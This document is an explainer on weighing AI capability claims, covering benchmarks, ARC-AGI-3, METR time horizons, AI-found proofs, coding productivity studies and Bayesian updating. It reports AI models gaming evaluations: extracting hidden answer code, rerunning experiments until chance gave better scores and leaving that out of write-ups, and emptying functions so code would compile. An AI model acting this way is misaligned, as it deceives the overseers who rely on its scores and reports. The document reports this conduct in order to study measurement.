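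5. What did people score? The human figure may be missing, or it may come from the wrong people, such as students when the claim is about doctors.
6. Have models already reached the top of the scale? If so, the leading models bunch together just below the maximum, or the margins of error become enormous.

The order saves work, because a fair run of a test that measures the wrong ability is still no help.

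Reviewers who examine benchmarks closely often find problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI rated one recently reviewed benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". It could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Nobody can directly observe a language model's "reasoning" either.

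*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark builders deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and filtered them by keyword, then with an AI model, and finally by hand. The remaining 445 papers each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its builders claimed.

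About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Other good practices were less common:

- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to;
- 32.4% compared the models with people;
- 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The 16% figure matters most immediately to readers because, without an error margin, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky run.

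Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that its creators present as a test of reasoning. A model needs to understand the text, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but say that leaked questions have probably raised scores over time, since models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can solve school word problems than that it can reason.

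One way to test validity is to compare scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Models' scores on different mathematics tests should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with reading scores as with scores on other mathematics tests, the test may be measuring reading.

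The review's percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its questions are still useful for the newer tests that companies now cite.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it, preferably in few actions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game but that the leading models scored under 1%.

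ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, one for each setup, for the model OpenAI launched in September. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The July figures come from MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
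| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, earlier setups) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ mainly in what information carries over between moves. Models like Astra reason privately before each move. In the standard setup, only the notes a model saves carry over. In the adapted setup, its private reasoning carries over too, and the software condenses the history when it gets long.

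This difference mattered in July, when the official setup still discarded private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older moves too. OpenAI argued that this kept GPT-5.6 Sol from learning over time and did not match how its products work. Changing those two settings nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut the text it produced to a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard approach for everyone to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both setups, which seems the right solution.

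Memory accounts for the gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in the two setups. Human players also remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapted setup is a reasonable test of what the product can do. The standard setup is better for ranking models, and Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra there. Comparing Astra's 100% from the adapted setup with Fable's 79% from the standard one would wrongly rank Astra first.

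OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly pointed out the lower score, but its headline overstates the harness's role. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplied no answers, and Sol had reached only 38.3% two months earlier with much the same memory settings.

Scores rose by a large amount under either setup. Some of the increase from under 1% to 70% or more may come from changes to the standard setup, which now lets models keep notes. Memory settings were similar, however, for the increase from Sol's 38.3% to Astra's 99.9%. Sol played the public games, which are harder than the semi-private ones Astra played, but ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets to differ by no more than about 15 points. Most of the 60-point gain must therefore come from a better model.

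### The remaining checks on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The ARC-AGI games test a narrow part of that ability, with fixed rules and clear goals. Their results are good evidence of learning in a small, predictable world, which is less than the "AGI" in the name suggests but more than most school-style tests measure.

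Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the scores. ARC Prize tests leading models on a "semi-private" set of games and requires their developers not to keep the data. It admits that some leakage is possible because it must send the games to the companies' servers. But its published replays show Astra recording the rules and positions of each game in a compact notation it made up as it played. A model that was only repeating stored solutions would have little need for such notes.

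ARC Prize runs the tests itself. It discloses the donations it accepts from AI laboratories and says donors have no influence over what it tests or publishes. However, it runs each test only once, which makes its results less reliable. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and 17.5% with a little, an odd result that could be partly luck. Fable 5.2's lead of about nine points over GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore uncertain.

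The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but each of the twelve published GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000. Anyone comparing Astra with a model that ARC Prize tested under the cap should look at the costs as well as the scores.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. Because this excludes people who failed, the baseline is probably harder to beat than an average person's performance. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

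One model has scored 100% on the adapted setup, so that setup can no longer show improvement, though the standard one still can. Very low scores can be just as uninformative. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the previous version of the test in May 2025, when *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treated anything below 5% as noise. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on that version, according to Mowshowitz.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Its designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new version will start low however capable the models are. A low score on the newest version is therefore weak evidence that progress has stalled, and how quickly scores rise is more informative.

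### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage has a ceiling, but a length of time doesn't. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

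1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the successful times in a way that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with the success rate falling as tasks get longer.
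4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, it is equivalent to:

success rate / failure rate = (h / t)^β

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks (invented figures). Its ratio of successes to failures is 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones, so:

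(h / 1)^β = 4 and (h / 16)^β = 1/4

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1 and *h* is 4. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. No curve fits every point in real results from about 230 tasks, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours. It also doesn't mean that the model passes every four-hour task half the time. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

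### The latest horizons

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours after the correction (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure (5 to 40) |

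METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

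Progress has been faster than some well-informed forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, already thought this forecast was much too conservative.

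### How far to trust a horizon

The figures for the best models are much less precise than they look. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were even harder to interpret because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In a June report, METR (2026) estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as success. Readers therefore need to know how cheating was counted to interpret a score for Sol, and METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

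OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but adds that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside tester is better than none, but readers may want to check what the tester was free to publish.

A few tasks can also change a result substantially. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that this happened because there were so few tasks. Leaked answers could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and most of the drop came from a few optimisation tasks of a kind the model is generally good at.

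Passing more easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This is because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which can push the 50% point further out.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change more if there is a bias that ErnestScribbler had no data to test, such as stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

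Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many of the world's knowledge workers. But equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten. Part of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looked, but that doesn't explain the growth since 2025, which took place on longer tasks.

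The main limit on what a horizon means is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks were mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program could mark. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire with little background knowledge, not an employee who knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolated METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison uses estimates derived from a general index of AI scores, so it is a better argument against extrapolating the chart than against METR's measurements.

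METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can reasonably rely on the trend for tasks with checkable answers, but should treat any single time horizon as uncertain by a factor of at least two and not apply it to other kinds of work.

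### Proofs of open problems

Some of the strongest evidence of 2026 did not come from benchmarks. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under the usual assumptions of computer science, for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof has a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

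In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the startup's system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified this proof too, and Aaronson writes that human experts have gone through and understood it.

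Readers can assess these results without deciding what "AGI" or "reasoning" means. The mathematicians who posed the problems had defined success long before, and the comparison with people is clear because experts had tried and failed. The answers could not have been in the training data, since no proof existed. A system could still have combined published ideas, as human mathematicians do. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

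Who ran the system also matters less, because anyone can recheck the proof in Lean. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

The proofs show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. Companies announce their successes, so outsiders rarely learn how many problems a system attempted, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Credit can also be hard to assign. OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a result about the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, relied on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the proof had not properly credited that work.

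Even so, they justify a large change in beliefs about AI and mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November 2026, a year after the expert panel gave such a result a 60% chance by 2040.

### Inventing a training method

A system that writes a proof has an unusually reliable way to check whether it has succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of research where success is harder to recognise. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

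The comparison was with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method. But it also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for time. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, and Owen and Bye say its method failed to improve performance.

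The models' own accounts were misleading. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have concluded that both models had succeeded. Lean would have rejected a false proof immediately, but to check a noisy experiment, an independent person needs to repeat it.

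Such a test quickly becomes outdated as newer models are released. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, and it searched the starting code for "SDPO" by name, so its score is weak evidence of an ability to invent. Astra still fell short of the published method, which suggests that carrying out a research idea was difficult even for a model that had memorised it.

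The test covers one method and a handful of models, so it can't show that AI is unable to invent training methods. It also doesn't contradict the proofs, some of which came from more advanced, unreleased systems. But a forecaster estimating when AI will automate AI research should give the 15% result more weight than the proofs, because the test's task is much closer to AI research. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other discoveries. For a fair comparison, each new model will need to be tested on a discovery that its training data doesn't contain.

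## Checking results in actual use

A model that does well on tests makes little difference until people review, install and use its work. So after checking the scores, a forecaster should look at finished work, as DEC did when it weighed XCON's savings against the cost of maintaining it.

Reports about AI in business often confuse four quantities. Investment is the money spent on building or buying AI systems. Adoption is how many people use them. Activity is how much work those people do, such as how much code they write. Output is what reaches customers, such as a new version of a program. Suppose a software company spends $1 million on AI tools, 90% of its programmers use them, they write twice as much code, and the company releases 10% more products. A journalist could truthfully report any one of these figures, and each would give readers a different impression.

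### Investment, revenue and adoption

Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It made these commitments before demand was clear, so the sum mainly reflects the demand the company expects.

Revenue is better evidence because customers have to pay. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue for July to September almost tripled from a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, but its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss.

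AI companies often quote a run rate instead of quarterly revenue. This is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), but definitions vary. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Later reports gave about $50 billion for the same time, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the difference to accounting. Four times OpenAI's quarterly revenue is only $40 billion. Quarterly revenue is therefore safer for comparing companies or tracking one over time.

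The blogger Dubach cites three surveys in which 90% to 93% of developers used AI tools, so adoption among programmers can hardly rise any further, however much the tools improve.

Repeat purchases are more informative. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which normally means existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. They presumably found the product worth buying, but their spending doesn't show how much more they produced with it.

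### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their completed pull requests within a year, using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

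To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. They subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone. By this method, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling happened among all developers at the same time, in early 2026. Better models or automated reviewers could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI.

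Reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 because there were more changes to reverse, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. That is reassuring about quality, though reversals don't reveal faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which counts against the possibility that engineers with a numerical target were splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers, and it took place under favourable conditions, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

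Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Anyone who judged the company's progress by what it paid Anthropic per developer would have seen a twentyfold increase.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed work further towards the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because many were probably using AI privately.

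The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = without the tools) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This is compatible with the doubling of pull requests that He and colleagues found at one company, because they measured a middle stage of the process and did not count releases. A release can contain any number of changes, so counting releases misses improvements that make each one better.

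Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work people still do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's work and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1, then:

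output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The company needs more reviewers, or AI that can do some of the reviewing, to raise output further.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

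Activity can also mislead when AI does work that people would have done anyway. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by just 3.6%. The study came out in January 2026, before the year's strongest models.

Users can misjudge how much AI helps them, so its effects need to be measured. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown is an outdated guide to current tools, and Dubach notes that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how large the gains are now.

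### A rewrite in eleven days

Averages can hide what the best systems do in good conditions. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had been causing crashes. The program had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the method:

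1. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files.
2. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked only for reasons why the result was wrong.
3. Up to 64 copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests.
4. Sumner merged the new version once all the existing tests passed on six platforms.

One engineer supervised the work, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* assumes $300,000 per engineer, which would bring the total to $900,000. The difference is not a saving, though, because Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand.

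Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so outside evidence is useful. In July Willison searched the files of Anthropic's Claude Code program and found the rewritten Bun there, which means many people were already running it. The rewrite had introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

The conditions for the rewrite were unusually good. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they are written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version. Claude also needed supervision. When asked to make the code compile, it began replacing faulty functions with empty ones until Sumner changed the instructions. Few companies have tests this thorough, so the rewrite is a poor guide to the average project, but it is strong evidence that AI can do a very large job when a program can check the result.

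On 19 July, Bun's latest full release on GitHub was still the old version from May. Anyone counting only full releases would have missed the whole rewrite for at least two months.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

People who doubt AI's usefulness often cite *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. NANDA reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. These were not random samples, so they don't give a reliable failure rate for all companies.

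The percentage is also a share of all organisations in the study, though people usually describe it as a share of pilots. For AI tools built for a specific business task, NANDA reports that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. NANDA added to the confusion by describing the 5% as a share of pilots in its summary.

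NANDA's definition of success was also strict, requiring a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that saved staff time but didn't measure the savings could count as a failure. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting they had deployed one.

A 25% success rate would still disappoint many buyers. NANDA's interviews are reasonable evidence that companies struggled to fit custom tools into their work in early 2025, but they are weak evidence of what the underlying models could do, and weaker still for the models of late 2026.

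### What spending and slow effects leave open

Heavy investment does not show that an AI system is highly capable, though some people infer this. IBM spent billions on Watson Health in the hope that its products would help patients, before anyone knew whether they would. Anthropic's commitments to spend money on computers are relevant to a forecast for 2030, because the computers can make later models more capable, but they are not evidence of what its models can do today.

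The opposite mistake is to infer low capability from a small economic effect. A capable system can take years to change what companies produce.

Companies have to reorganise to benefit fully from AI. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked and trained their staff. At the company they studied, developers' pull requests rose by only about 12% when they first used AI. Most of the gain came with continued use, and the company did not approach its target until the tenth month.

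People also have to check the work. Total pull requests at that company more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review took over much of the rest. The problem extends beyond that company. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common.

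Regulation can stop a capable system from being used at all. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made Fable, the model behind the rewrite, unavailable. The controls stopped people from producing work with the model but did not make it less capable.

Delay can also be an excuse for a product that doesn't work, so it needs evidence. If review is the obstacle, finished work should wait longer for approval, whereas if the AI's work is poor, reviewers should send it back more often and engineers should reverse more of it. In a study at one company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but they went through no more rounds of revision, and the share of reversals stayed flat. Slow review is therefore the better explanation at that company. Nobody has comparable evidence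 for the new apps that few people use, and poor quality may still explain their low use.

In the table, usefulness means what people gain from a system.

| Observation | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- |
| Money committed to future computing | Neither |
| Nearly all developers use AI tools | Usefulness, but weakly, since employers may require it |
| Customers return and spend more | Usefulness |
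| More code changes, with no larger share reversed | Capability |
| A large rewrite that passes its tests and that people run | Both |
| A company abandons a pilot | Low usefulness in that company |
| More new apps but no more use | Little added usefulness so far; capability remains open |

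## Revising a forecast when a new claim arrives

A forecaster who has a starting estimate and some new evidence must decide how far to move the estimate. The usual method uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

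Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however impressive it sounds.

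### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a company's new system can complete at least 90% of routine office tasks without help.

The company announces that the system meets the threshold. This is easy to claim even if it's false, so the forecaster thinks the company would make the claim with probability 0.9 if the system met the threshold and 0.6 if it didn't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

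Then an outside tester gives the system a held-out test, and it passes. The forecaster thinks a system that met the threshold would pass with probability 0.7, and one that didn't meet it with probability 0.1. The ratio is 7, so the odds rise to 2.625 and the probability to about 72%.

Had the system failed the test, the ratio would have been 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, and the estimate would have fallen from 27% to 11%. The absence of an announcement is also evidence. If the company had been free to make the announcement and hadn't, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, and the estimate would have fallen from 20% to about 6%. People often miss this kind of evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) describes experiments in which many participants ignored information they did not see, even though its absence was informative. But silence from an AI laboratory is weaker evidence than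 these figures suggest, because laboratories sometimes keep their best models secret.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Input changed | Low value → final estimate | High value → final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate (20%) | 5% → 36% | 50% → 91% |
| Chance of the announcement if the threshold is not met (0.6) | 0.3 → 84% | 0.9 → 64% |
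| Chance of passing if the threshold is met (0.7) | 0.5 → 65% | 0.9 → 77% |
| Chance of passing if the threshold is not met (0.1) | 0.02 → 93% | 0.3 → 47% |

The starting estimate and the last row matter most. Leaked answers and selective reporting make it easier for a weak system to pass, so it is worth spending more time on them than on how often a good system might fail.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the test provides evidence the announcement didn't. If the company made its announcement because the system had just passed a very similar test, another pass is less surprising, so 7 is too high.

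### Ten reports of one announcement

Suppose ten news sites report the company's announcement. They would report it whether or not the claim is true, so each report has a ratio of about 1 and the forecast should stay at 27%. A reader who counts each report as new evidence would instead multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and go from 20% to 94%. A journalist who tries the system on some forms does have new evidence.

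People make this mistake in experiments as well. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count overlapping signals, so their beliefs swing too far when the same story reaches them repeatedly. In the main experiment, 47 people received overlapping signals and another 47 received independent ones. On a scale from 0 (no double counting) to 1 (full double counting), the median was 0.68 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. With overlapping signals, the median was still 0.65 when people were paid more, but it fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. A 2013 version of the paper reports the same bias when people used real news reports to predict economic growth.

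A claim can also get stronger as people pass it on. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online list of these problems, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and "open" on the list meant only that Bloom didn't know of one. Several excited posts that weekend repeated the same misreading of "open", so they weren't separate evidence for the claim.

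Repeated checks count as different if each could have caught an error that the others missed. For example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. That rules out a fault in one person's computer, but it can't reveal a bug in Lean itself, because they all ran the same software.

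Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the proof checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that separately written checkers help because a bug in one would hopefully not be in another. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted Alpöge's proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Two more tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier statement.

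Agreement among checkers is much stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so suppose a reader starts by giving a new claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Suppose also that three checkers accept the proof, and that each would accept a false proof one time in 100 (the actual checks were much stronger). If their mistakes are independent, a false proof gets past all three one time in a million, and the reader should end at about 99.9%. If they all share the same bugs, the second and third checkers add nothing, and the reader should end at only about 9%.

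### When the meaning changes and the machines don't

A forecast of "AGI" can change without any new evidence about machines. Suppose a group of forecasters uses three definitions of AGI and weights each one by how many forecasters use it. For each definition, they estimate the chance that a system will meet it by the end of 2028. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Definition of AGI | Chance, first forecast | Old weight | New weight | Chance, a year later |
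| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does most office tasks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Matches a typical professional in most desk occupations | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Matches the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The blended forecast with the old weights is:

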